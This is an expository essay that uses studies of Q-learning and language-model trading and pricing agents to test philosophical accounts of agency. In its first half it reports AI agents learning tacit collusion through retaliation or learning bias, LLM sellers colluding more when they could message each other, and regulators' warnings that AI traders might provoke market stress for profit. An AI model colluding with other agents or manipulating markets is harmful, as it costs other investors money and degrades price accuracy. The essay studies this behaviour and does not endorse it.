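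A learning trader earns the difference between the asset's value and its price, multiplied by the size of its order. A bigger order also moves the price toward the asset's value, so the trader earns less on each unit. In the main simulations, each unit ordered moves the price by about 0.002. The table shows what happens when an asset is worth 1 more than average and the noise traders happen not to trade.

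| First trader's order | Second trader's order | Price above average | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 167 | 125 | 0.58 | 69.4 | 52.1 |
| 167 | 167 | 0.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

If both traders order about 167, neither can earn more by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. If both order 125, they make the largest possible joint profit, as a cartel would. But either could then earn more by ordering 167, at the other's expense.

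Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the competitive level toward the cartel level:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. Each session continued until both traders' policies had stayed the same for a million rounds, which took 20 million to 50 billion rounds.

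Averaged over the simulated asset values, the formulas behind the table give each trader about 49 per round under competition and 55 in a cartel. Traders earned about 54 both with very little noise trading and with heavy noise trading, roughly 10 percent more than under competition and closer to the cartel level. With very little noise trading, Δ averaged about 0.75. Collusion was weaker at intermediate levels of noise.

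### Holding back because of punishment

When noise is low, the last price shows fairly accurately how much the other trader ordered. A two-row table is enough to show how this can support collusion. The entries below assume that both traders have the same table and that every asset is worth 1 more than average. A price is "modest" if it came from two cautious orders and "extreme" if at least one trader was aggressive.

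| Last price | Entry for a cautious order (125) | Entry for an aggressive order (167) |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1,250 | 1,125 |
| Extreme | 1,108 | 1,111 |

After a modest price, both traders place the cautious order because it has the higher entry. This keeps the price modest and earns each of them 62.5 per round, or 62.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 1,250 in total after discounting. An aggressive order would earn 69.4 immediately but produce an extreme price. Both traders respond to an extreme price with aggressive orders, which earn each of them only 55.6 per round, or 1,111 in total after discounting. The aggressive order is therefore worth 69.4 + 0.95 × 1,111 = 1,125, less than the cautious one.

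In this small table the punishment never ends. The traders in the study went back to cautious orders after about two rounds, but even two rounds can be enough to make an aggressive order unprofitable. One such order gains a trader 6.9, and the two rounds of punishment cost it 6.6 and 6.3 after discounting.

Nobody wrote such a table for the traders, but Dou and colleagues explain how learning can produce one. Early in training, when both traders order mostly at random, aggressive orders do better on average, so they get higher entries. As random orders become rare, both traders settle into aggressive trading, and the low profits lower the entries in the extreme-price row. This in turn lowers the entry for an aggressive order after a modest price, because that order leads to an extreme price. Eventually that entry falls below the one for a cautious order, which has hardly changed. Both traders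 then become cautious, and the higher profits raise the cautious entry further. After an extreme price, the aggressive entry is still the highest, so the threat remains.

To check that this mechanism was responsible, Dou and colleagues withheld the last price from the traders. Collusion disappeared, and Δ fell to zero.

### Holding back because of bad luck

When noise trading is heavy, a trader can learn little from the last price about what the other trader did, so it can't base a threat on that price. Dou and colleagues attribute the high profits in this market to a fault in the learning process.

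Suppose the noise traders' orders are typically about 100 units, as in the high-noise simulations. A trader's entries are 62.5 for the cautious order and 64 for the aggressive one, ignoring later profits, which its choice doesn't affect here. The aggressive order really earns 69.4 on average against a cautious rival, so its entry is already too low. The trader places it, but in that round the noise traders also buy 150 units and drive up the price, and the trader earns only 19.4. To keep the example short, let α be 0.05:

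0.95 × 64 + 0.05 × 19.4 = 61.8

The cautious order now has the higher entry, so the trader switches to it. The entry for the aggressive order stays at 61.8 until the trader places that order at random, which happens less often as training continues. Lucky results don't have this lasting effect. If the noise traders had sold 150 units instead, the aggressive entry would have risen to 66.8, but the trader would have kept placing that order and later results would have corrected the estimate.

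Bad luck can also reduce the profit on a cautious order, but noise affects profit in proportion to the order's size. The purchase of 150 units costs the trader 50 on an aggressive order and only 37.5 on a cautious one. Over millions of rounds, aggressive orders are therefore more likely to end up with entries that are too low, an error that Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning bias". When both traders make this error, both earn more than they would by trading accurately. Dou and colleagues label the two kinds of collusion "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

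### Forcing one trader to deviate

Both mechanisms produce nearly the same profits, so profits can't be used to distinguish them. Dou and colleagues therefore forced one trader to place a more aggressive order for a single round after training, and observed what happened next.

In both markets, the forced order moved the price, raised the profit of the trader who placed it and lowered the other trader's. In the low-noise market, both traders then traded more aggressively in the next round, and both lost profits. In the high-noise market, the first trader returned to its usual order and the second never reacted.

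| | Little noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per trader | About 54 | About 54 |
| Who loses the money | Information-insensitive investors | The same investors, and noise traders |
| Response to one aggressive order | Both traders trade aggressively | None |
| Effect of giving later profits more weight | More collusion | Almost none |

The trader that was forced to deviate also joined in the punishment, because both traders respond to the price rather than to each other. A sudden purchase by noise traders set off the same response, although neither trader had done anything unusual. A shock of about 0.25 percent of a typical order had no effect, while shocks of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all led to similarly aggressive trading. Human cartels can also have trouble telling cheating from an outside shock. In a well-known 1984 theory, firms that can't see each other's sales start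 a temporary price war whenever the market price falls far enough, whatever the cause.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, made the forced deviation a more controlled test. They copied a running market, forced a deviation in the copy and gave both versions the same random draws, so any later difference had to come from the deviation. At an ordinary level of noise, their Q-learning traders closed 86 percent of the gap between competitive and cartel trading, but the rival never reacted to the deviation. With a tenth of that noise, the rival reacted only weakly, and deviating was still profitable.

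Tran and Yu's market has no information-insensitive investors, which may explain why this seems to contradict the low-noise result. Dou and colleagues had already found that punishment fails without many such investors, because informed traders must then trade so cautiously that prices reveal little about their orders. Together, the studies suggest that learned punishment needs rather special conditions, while the learning bias appears in many markets. A one-round test can also miss a strategy that punishes only large or repeated deviations.

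### Earlier evidence from pricing algorithms

Economists had already found both patterns in programs that set prices for goods. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs compete as sellers. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. Tran and Yu confirmed the punishment with their own test. One period after a seller cut its price, its rival made a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller lost money overall.

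Abada and Lambin's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) showed that similar results could arise because programs had explored too little, without any sophisticated strategy. The programs in that study operated batteries, buying and selling power, and quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reported in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023) that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. Even consistently high prices or profits are therefore weak evidence of a strategy.

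What happens as algorithms improve depends on why they seem to collude. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the ones that only seem to collude, so better algorithms might end the apparent collusion. Dou and colleagues also found that a trader gains by learning more accurately than a crude rival. But when the traders learned their own value of α, both could settle on crude learning, which kept their joint profits high. That result may not apply to real firms, because an engineer who sees that a better algorithm would earn more can install it without waiting for the program to find this out by trial and error.

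### What the three views say about the traders

A trader holds back strategically if it does so because of how others would respond. The low-noise traders meet this description, at least in the sense that the expected response lowers the value of an aggressive order. The high-noise traders don't, because no response follows an aggressive order and their restraint comes from inaccurate estimates.

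An observer using Dennett's approach can recognize this difference if they can watch forced deviations. "It wants profit" predicts much of what both kinds of trader do, such as buying when the asset is worth more than its price. "It expects retaliation" correctly predicts that the low-noise traders will become less cautious if later profits count for less. This prediction fails for the high-noise traders. Tran and Yu found that a trader trained to value only the current round's profit, for which later retaliation doesn't matter, held back even more than one that also valued later profits. "It wrongly believes that aggressive orders pay badly" better predicts how the high-noise traders behave.

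The answer is more complicated on the view that agents choose by expected results. A Q-learning trader compares estimates of what each order will earn, whereas Shannon's chess dictionary contains only the moves. But the trader doesn't work out those estimates from a model of the market. Hao Yang, a finance researcher who discussed the study by Dou and colleagues at a workshop, pointed out that Q-learning programs can't reason strategically and have no model of their opponent. Dou and colleagues agree that the process is "purely pattern recognition", and that the traders never infer from a price what their rival ordered. Adlam and colleagues require an agent to have a model of the world, so they would not count these traders as agents.

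After training, someone could delete all the numbers and keep only the best order for each of the 3,100 situations. The trader would no longer compare anything, but it would behave exactly as before, including the punishment, so no other trader could notice the change. Anyone who thinks agency requires comparison has to say that the deletion turned an agent into a tool.

The result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on whether the trader is still learning. Suppose someone replaces the rival with a program that always orders 125 units. An aggressive order would now earn 69.4 in every round instead of 62.5. A trader with a frozen policy would keep placing restrained orders, even though the rival no longer punishes aggressive ones. The same happened with the frozen policy that kept choosing the wrong side after the cheese had moved.

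A trader that is still learning can adapt only if it also still explores. If it always places the order with the highest entry in its table, it never tries the aggressive order after a modest price, and the aggressive order's entry stays at 1,125. Under Dou and colleagues' schedule, random orders are very rare after about a hundred million rounds, so a trader can still be updating its table and be almost as unable to adapt as one whose table is frozen.

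The test is more informative about the training process. With little noise, traders that couldn't respond to the last price learned to compete, so training produced restraint only where restraint affected the rival's next move. With heavy noise, restraint hardly depended on its later effects. The high-noise training process still pursues profit in other ways, since it produces traders that buy undervalued assets. It can therefore count as a profit-seeking agent even though its collusion is a mistake and not part of that pursuit.

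The third view treats the two kinds of trader alike. In both markets, a person chose profit as the reward, and nobody asked for collusion. Coscia, by contrast, ordered programs that would work like a decoy, and B2C2's programmer picked the disputed prices himself. Under a design-intent test, both kinds of trader are tools that use a method their makers never chose. Barandiaran and colleagues would also reject both as agents, because the reward comes from outside the traders and they have nothing at stake.

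This counts against the idea that a tool becomes an agent when it behaves in ways nobody designed. Nobody designed the high-noise traders' restraint or the low-noise traders' punishment, but the restraint is closer to a software bug than to a plan, so a program can behave in an undesigned way without intending anything. If the low-noise trader is an agent, that is because of how it chooses its orders, and it chose them in the same way before it learned to collude.

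### Collusion without an agreement

Dou and colleagues write that their traders collude "without agreement, communication, or intent". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that this makes no sense. He takes collusion to mean a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, and asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent.

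The researchers can reply that they explicitly define collusion by behavior: an outcome is collusive if the traders together earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Economists have long used "tacit collusion" for high prices that firms maintain through threats alone. The harm doesn't depend on intent either. In the example above, the price moves only halfway to the asset's true value when the traders collude, compared with two-thirds of the way when they compete, so other investors get a less accurate price.

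This reply works well for the traders that punish, but less well for those with a learning bias. Tran and Yu hold that collusion requires that members who cheat be punished. By that standard, two traders who both underestimate aggressive orders are not colluding, any more than two shopkeepers who both overestimate what their customers will pay. Brown's complaint about the word is therefore fair for traders with a learning bias, but it doesn't settle what the law should do about traders that punish. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel report that the fear that existing cartel law wouldn't cover a "meeting" of artificial minds has led to various proposals to change it.

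Yang had doubts about applying the results to real markets. Online training is costly, so it may be much shorter than in the simulations, and conditions probably vary too much for a program to get enough experience of any one market. At one round per second, 20 million rounds would take about 230 days and 50 billion would take nearly 1,600 years. At a thousand rounds per second, those times would fall to less than six hours and about 19 months. Yang also asked whether a program whose behavior matches economic theory has truly "learned" the principles behind it.

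Dou and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, not a forecast. They can add that they made collusion harder by giving the traders very little memory, and that punishment became more effective when the traders could use a longer history. Their rule for ending a session was also very strict, so the collusive pattern may have appeared long before the last round. None of this answers the worry about changing markets, since a trader can learn to expect punishment only if its rivals behave consistently for long enough. The researchers don't need to claim that the traders learned any principles, because a threat can work on a trader whose table merely reflects the cost of past punishments.

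### Traders built from language models

Language models avoid some of these practical problems. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes Fish and colleagues' argument that Q-learning programs often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, whereas a language model can start setting prices in many different markets from written instructions. Fish and colleagues found that language models kept prices above the competitive level.

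Tran and Yu applied their test to thirteen language models given instructions but no special training. None of the models that traded assets punished a deviation unless the researchers had told it to. Some results looked like a cartel only because the models barely changed their orders when the volume of noise trading changed. This weak response also made their trading look competitive in a small market and more restrained than a cartel in a large one. GPT-5.5, using step-by-step reasoning, traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

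When the models set prices for goods, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, while a seller interested only in current profit would have matched about a third of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

The models' writing was a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Other pricing models mentioned them in up to 16 percent but never retaliated. When Tran and Yu let one small model's traders exchange messages, about four in five messages proposed acting together, yet no trader threatened another or responded to a deviation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested a language model against a Q-learning program that had finished training. The language model wrote that it wanted to keep prices stable, but lasting collusion never developed.

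Communication may still make collusion more likely. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how trading works, describes simulated auctions in which sellers built from language models colluded more when they could talk to each other directly. Instructions about oversight or urgency also changed their behavior.

In one experiment, Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to set prices. They trained some copies against a rival that always matched the model's last price. These copies learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. Other copies faced a rival that repeatedly undercut them, and they learned to match its cuts. They then paired each copy with itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first kind, a seller could gain by cutting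 its price by 10 percent, because the other seller did nothing. In the second, the other seller matched the cut, and the seller that had made it lost money.

The second kind of pair therefore enforced a cartel, although only in four of nine training runs and only against fairly large price cuts. The model had never trained against a copy of itself, and it learned to match prices because matching was profitable against a cheating rival. Matching also deters cheating, but that isn't why the model learned it. So a forced deviation can show that a threat exists without showing that training favored the threat for its deterrent effect. To find that out, researchers also have to vary what the system trains against, as Tran and Yu did. Their models were small, and larger ones may learn strategies that these never tried.

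### Manipulation and real markets

A trading algorithm could also learn to manipulate a market without a partner. Q-learning credits an order with the profits that follow it, so an order that loses money now can still have the highest entry if it changes the market in a way that pays later. News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* quotes a warning from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee also warned that models might facilitate collusion.

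Simulations support some of these concerns more than others. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with two of the researchers, Dou describes collusive trading as a form of market manipulation. The simulated traders did learn to make prices less accurate, but they did so by trading less aggressively. Their behavior isn't evidence that a program would learn to cause a crisis, which would require finding a profitable sequence of actions that starts with a loss.

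The committee presented such behavior as a future risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) says that trading models based on autonomous AI did not yet appear to be widely used, though firms might plausibly adopt them. Trading firms were already using established AI techniques to improve the predictions behind rule-based strategies.

The Bank has since studied the risk more closely. In April 2026, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations and working with foreign counterparts to understand how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding, in which many traders make the same move at once. In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a warning from committee member Jonathan Hall that autonomous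 trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile. That month, the committee also assessed what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Herding and collusion are different problems, but shared mistakes can contribute to both. Traders that learn from similar data may all sell at the same moment, or may all underestimate aggressive orders. Goldstein says in the Wharton interview that similar algorithms make collusion easier but aren't necessary for it. Dou and colleagues found collusion between traders with different values of α, but both used Q-learning. A language model and a Q-learning program did not collude, which suggests that larger differences between algorithms may prevent collusion.

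The best evidence of algorithmic collusion outside simulations comes from retail rather than financial markets. Dou and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. For finance, they mention a remark by Gary Gensler, then head of the US securities regulator, that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. The remark doesn't show whether those machines were responding to threats, sharing a bias or following similar rules written by people.

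A regulator would need to know whether the collusion came from punishment or from a learning bias, because the remedies differ. Preventing programs from using past prices would remove the punishment in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market, but not a learning bias. More accurate learning would reduce the bias but could leave the punishment in place. Abada and Lambin suggest that a regulator could also intervene while the programs are still learning. Tran and Yu recommend identifying the mechanism by testing a firm's program in a replica of its market, since nobody can copy a live market and force one of its traders to deviate.

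## How to decide which verdicts are right

A regulator can find out why a trading program holds back without deciding whether the program is an agent. The experiments don't settle that question, because people who agree about every result may still apply different tests for agency. When a test's verdict seems odd, either the test or our intuition may be wrong. Searle rejected any theory that gave thermostats beliefs, while McCarthy kept the theory and gave up the intuition that thermostats have none. To choose between them, we need standards that don't assume either verdict.

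### Four standards applied to one trader

Consider one of Dou and colleagues' low-noise traders after someone has frozen its table. Four reasonable standards give conflicting advice about it.

A test should give the right answer in cases we are sure about, such as that people are agents and rocks are not. Nearly every serious test does this, so to choose between them we need a case closer to the trader. A vending machine gives one fixed response to each button, and hardly anyone thinks it is an agent. The frozen trader gives one fixed response to each of 3,100 situations. If the number of fixed responses makes no difference, the trader isn't an agent either.

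A test should also help to explain behavior, and this favors the opposite verdict. The description "it seeks profit, and it holds back because aggressive orders bring retaliation" summarizes most of the trader's table. It also explains why the cautious orders come after modest prices, which nobody would learn from reading the table's 3,100 entries one by one.

The explanation that the trading algorithm seeks profit fails in unfamiliar conditions. A profit seeker would place bigger orders once its rival stopped retaliating, but the frozen algorithm, which no longer learns, keeps its orders small. The explanation that it repeats what it learned predicts this correctly, which counts against calling the algorithm an agent.

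Finally, a verdict can be useful for assigning responsibility. Suppose two firms' trading algorithms collude and other investors lose money. If a court looks at what the programmers knew, as the majority did in the B2C2 case, it will find that they knew nothing about the collusion. The firms may still have to answer for the algorithms if the court treats them like employees, which is a reason to call the algorithms agents.

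Two standards favor each verdict, but the standards should not count equally. Responsibility should count least, because a legislature can make firms liable for a dangerous tool without calling it an agent. Prediction in new conditions should count most, because anyone can check it without first knowing which systems are agents, and because the safety arguments about agents concern what a system will do in circumstances its designers did not foresee. Explanation matters most when two descriptions predict equally well. On this weighting, the frozen trader is not an agent, even though a goal summarizes well what it does in the market it trained in.

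Clear cases are best used to rule tests out. A test that excludes people or includes rocks is wrong, but a less certain intuition should give way to a test that does well on the other standards, especially when something other than agency explains the intuition. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, cites research showing that superficial features such as physical appearance strongly affect whether people attribute mental states to AI systems. A painted face might make a thermostat seem more like an agent, but that impression would not be evidence that it is one.

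The choice of firm cases can also mislead. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong writes that philosophers and physiologists usually start with systems that are clearly agents, study how they are organized and generalize. Philosophers mostly started with healthy adult humans, and many concluded that action requires reasons and that reasons require language. This excluded infants and all other animals, and the view has recently been heavily criticized. Healthy adults were firm cases, but they had many features that agency may not require.

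### Whether agency is a natural kind

Informed people disagree about much more than thermostats. A participant in an online forum listed about 20 borderline entities and asked which were agents. One reader answered that a thermostat was a very weak agent or not one at all, but said yes to an ant swarm, a robot arm, the company Amazon and a rocket that steers itself using estimates of its position. The reader thought the idea of an agent was unlikely to be useful for a bacterium's membrane and only sometimes useful for the United Kingdom. The reader said no to evolution, whereas Everitt speaks of an "agentic decision" by evolution. One person's answers can't show how common any opinion is, but they show that few of these cases are clear.

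The same reader thought agents were a cluster of things that share properties such as learning and planning, and doubted that agency had a sharp natural definition. Another forum writer went further and argued that agency is not a natural kind. A natural kind, such as gold, is a category that reflects how the world is rather than what people find useful. "Weed" is a useful word but not a natural kind, so botanists don't investigate whether a rose in a wheat field is really a weed.

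The writer compared agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that once we know all the facts about someone's body, memories and character, there is no further fact about whether they are the same person as before. Similarly, once we know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there may be no further fact about whether it is an agent.

The writer's main worry was that people who treat agency as a natural kind also assume an ideal form of it, in which a "real" agent maximizes a single measure of value. A common argument for this ideal is that anyone who falls short of it can be led through a series of trades that leaves them where they started, but with less money. In response, the writer gave the example of someone who has no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. She can avoid the trap by refusing to give up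 her current career for anything that isn't strictly better, so she never has to rank the two.

Commenters replied that this argument is about rationality, and that many accounts of agency don't mention maximizing anything. One asked what the writer meant by a natural kind. If a concept only has to be useful in science, agency may be as natural as many concepts in biology, and an argument that excludes agency might exclude those too. Another commenter thought that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any creature that can sense, move and handle things. The writer said that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind itself, and accepted that part of the disagreement might be about words.

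Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, suggest a middle position. They list seven capacities, including representation, expectation, planning and learning, and call the set a "functional kind" because these capacities let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has several of them, while a speck of dust carried along the same path by a draft has none.

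We can also test this position by checking whether systems with one of these capacities usually have the others. If they do, finding one is good evidence of the rest, and the category is worth keeping whatever we call it. The capacities tend to occur together in animals, which had to find food and avoid danger with the same body. Engineers can build them separately, so the category may work well for animals but badly for machines.

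### One concept with a sharp minimum

One way to deal with the disagreement is to set a minimum and keep to it. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, notes that two computer scientists warned as early as 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent proposes three requirements for AI systems:

- The system's actions must change its environment in a meaningful and lasting way.
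- It must pursue objectives through plans with several steps, and its goals must adapt to the environment instead of being fixed targets. People may supply the objectives.
- It must keep an updated representation of its environment that influences its decisions and persists from one interaction to the next.

The thermostat warms the room but doesn't plan. Stockfish plans many moves ahead. Dou and colleagues' trader moves prices and remembers the last one, but it doesn't plan. All three machines fail the second requirement because each has a fixed target or reward.

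These are clear answers, but the ban on fixed targets is hard to defend. A mountaineer who spends years trying to reach one summit, changing her route, equipment and companions but never her goal, is plainly an agent. If changing her route is enough to make her goal adaptive, Stockfish should pass too, because it changes its plan whenever the opponent blocks it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, face a similar difficulty. They deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within pre-programmed objectives. Since a fixed objective doesn't disqualify the mountaineer, this part of their argument must depend on who set the objective.

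Many chess engines store results from earlier searches and reuse them at the next move, and an operator can clear this store. An engine that kept its store would meet the memory requirement, but one whose store was cleared after every move might not. This is a strange result, because clearing the store may slow the search but doesn't change what the engine is searching for.

Some people would also fall short of the minimum. A woman with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has very little effect on her surroundings without someone's help. A man with severe amnesia may remember nothing of a conversation five minutes later. Bent can answer that the minimum applies only to AI systems. Bent avoids the word "agency", which carries wider philosophical meanings, and uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the features people associate with agents. Limiting the minimum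 to AI systems is fair if the aim is to help engineers understand one another, but then we can't use it to decide whether a machine has what makes people agents.

The line is also imprecise. The requirements don't specify how long a change must last or how much a goal must adapt, so two researchers could apply them to the same program and disagree. The line may also move if the minimum requirements are different. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require that a system's actions rest on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from a model of the world, and be explainable by its internal states. A chess engine with a readable evaluation function is more likely to qualify as an agent under these rules than under Bent's.

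A year after Bent's proposal, Lassiter and Bent (2026) reported in *Defining AI Agents* that the term still had no widely accepted definition. OpenAI's definition emphasized completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasized language models that direct their own processes and tool use.

### Degrees on several dimensions

Dung avoids a single dividing line for most purposes by describing each system with a profile on five dimensions.

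To be goal-directed at the lowest level, a system must seek out certain states in many situations and maintain them despite disturbances. Dung follows Dennett in requiring that a goal be useful for predicting, understanding or controlling the system. A higher level requires the system to represent the value of outcomes and how its actions lead to them, and to choose on that basis. A system that only learns which actions tend to bring reward stays at the lower level, which psychologists call habitual control.

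Autonomy means starting to act without someone's prompt and, at a higher level, relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy means affecting the world without a person in between. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to what helps reach later goals. Intentionality, the most demanding dimension, means acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them.

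He mentions chess engines and reinforcement learning as examples but doesn't score an ordinary thermostat, Stockfish or a trading algorithm that is still learning. The scores below come from applying his definitions to these three machines.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Stockfish | Learning trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline, since a short rule predicts it as well as a goal does | High, since it compares outcomes | Minimal, since it learns the value of each order |
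| Autonomy | Minimal, since it switches unprompted but never learns | None, since it waits for a command | More than minimal, since it acts unprompted and learns |
| Efficacy | High, since it heats a real room unaided | Low, since it affects only a game | Low in a simulation, higher in a real market |
| Planning | None | Some, since it looks ahead and has learned which positions to aim for | Minimal, since it gives up profit now for more later |
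| Intentionality | None | None | None |

Dung counts one system as having more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, neither the thermostat nor Stockfish has more agency than the other, because the thermostat scores higher on autonomy and efficacy while Stockfish scores higher on goal-directedness and planning. Stockfish and the trader can't be ranked either. The trader outranks the thermostat only if its effect on a real market counts as high efficacy, which is unclear because Dung's highest level of efficacy refers to the physical world.

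The profile conveys more than a yes or no. It handles the woman with locked-in syndrome well, since she scores low on efficacy and high on everything else. But some of the scores are odd. Dung doesn't count sensitivity to later goals as planning if it is entirely built in. An engine of Shannon's design, with a handwritten evaluation function, might therefore score zero for planning however far ahead it looked. Yet Dung also says that we can tell AlphaGo has some planning ability just from knowing that it simulates future moves.

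The yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent still arises in the first dimension, goal-directedness. Dung argues that a system without any goal-directedness is not an agent and can't score above zero on the other four dimensions. The thermostat is a borderline case, so most of its profile depends on the old dispute about whether a goal is useful enough in describing it. If it is, the thermostat keeps its high score for efficacy, but if not, it scores zero on everything, although it heats the room in the same way.

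Someone also has to choose the dimensions of agency. MacDermott and colleagues discuss eight, including coherence and self-preservation, which are not among Dung's five. They note that GPS navigators are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves. Dung defends his list as useful, but leaves open whether usefulness shows that an account is true or is simply what we want from one.

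Dimensions make it easier to collect evidence. Lassiter and Bent gathered measures for each of Bent's five dimensions of agenticness. A system is scored on these dimensions once it has met the minimum. One measure of navigation gives zero for failure and, for success, the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. Orseau and colleagues' triangle took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, so it scores 0.55. People who disagree about whether the triangle is an agent can agree on this number, but it measures skill rather than agency, and a well-thrown ball could score higher.

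### Verdicts relative to a description

Another response is that a system is an agent only under a particular description. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets three conditions for agency. An agent responds to its environment by changing state (interactivity), can change state without outside stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction" at which someone considers it.

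In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a set of observables, the features an observer has chosen to record, each with its possible values. If we watch a rock from ten meters away for ten seconds, it doesn't seem to interact with anything. But if we measure its temperature for a day, we find that it absorbs heat from the sun and gives it off at night.

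Menace, a learning machine that the researcher Donald Michie described in 1961, shows how a change of level can change the verdict. It plays noughts and crosses with about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it may face. Each box holds colored beads that stand for possible moves, and an operator draws one at random. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace made. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads of the colors that were drawn, and in time Menace stops losing.

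Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees no adaptation. Over a whole tournament, they see its choice of moves improve, so it meets all three conditions and counts as an agent. But someone who can also see the beads and the operator's instructions finds one unchanging procedure, and at that level Menace isn't adaptable. The learning trader gets the same three results, depending on whether we watch one order, watch a million rounds, or read its table and updating rule.

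If a system stops being adaptable, and so stops being an agent, at a level of description that shows its fixed learning rule, then it seems a firm could turn its trading algorithm into a non-agent by publishing the code. People would also stop being adaptable at that level if neuroscientists ever described all human learning as a fixed rule for changing connections in the brain. Since people are agents, seeing the mechanism can't by itself show that a system is not one.

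The conditions may also be too easy to meet. Floridi says that a swinging pendulum seems autonomous if the description leaves out gravity and resistance, adaptive if it includes air resistance, and interactive if it includes the whistling sound. If the description included air resistance and the whistling but left out gravity, the pendulum would apparently be an agent. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles also meet the three conditions. This objection is weaker, because a tentacle is a much more plausible agent than a pendulum.

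Levels also matter for responsibility. A user who can't see a program's code may have to treat it as an agent, while its designer can see how it works. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own method to compare the two views and argues that the designer remains responsible even when the user has to treat the program as an agent.

Abel and colleagues, who hold that agency is relative to a frame of reference, apply a similar idea to Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency. Besides deciding what counts as adaptation, an observer has to make three choices:

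- The boundary of a system can vary. A person's stick may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. A wall that falls over didn't start its own fall if the description includes the wrecking ball.
- Goals are too easy to find. A reward that is always zero fits any behavior, since nothing could earn more, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

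Abel and colleagues call all these choices arbitrary. Like Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, they show that an observer has to choose something, but not that every choice is equally good. The comparison with physics is also incomplete. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically or formally proved their claim.

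Even if verdicts about agency depend on which frame we choose, some verdicts are still wrong. Once two people agree to consider only the thermostat on the wall, they would be wrong to say that it will adapt to a heater that cools the room. People can also go wrong by changing frames partway through an argument. Someone might include the designers to say that the thermostat adapts, then leave them out to say that the goal is the thermostat's own.

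Some descriptions are worse than others. Floridi imagines watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is on. A rook that moves along its column seems to stand still, captures seem to happen by chance, and the game looks almost random. This observer might well conclude that Stockfish has no goal. A second observer who sees only the rows has the same trouble, but if the two combine their records, they recover the whole game. The fuller description accounts for everything in the partial ones and also explains why they looked random, so the verdict based on columns alone is a mistake, not just another point of view.

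Abel and colleagues don't settle how to choose a frame, but they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a guide. If a family wants to know what its thermostat will do tonight, predictive power is a reason to draw the boundary around the device on the wall.
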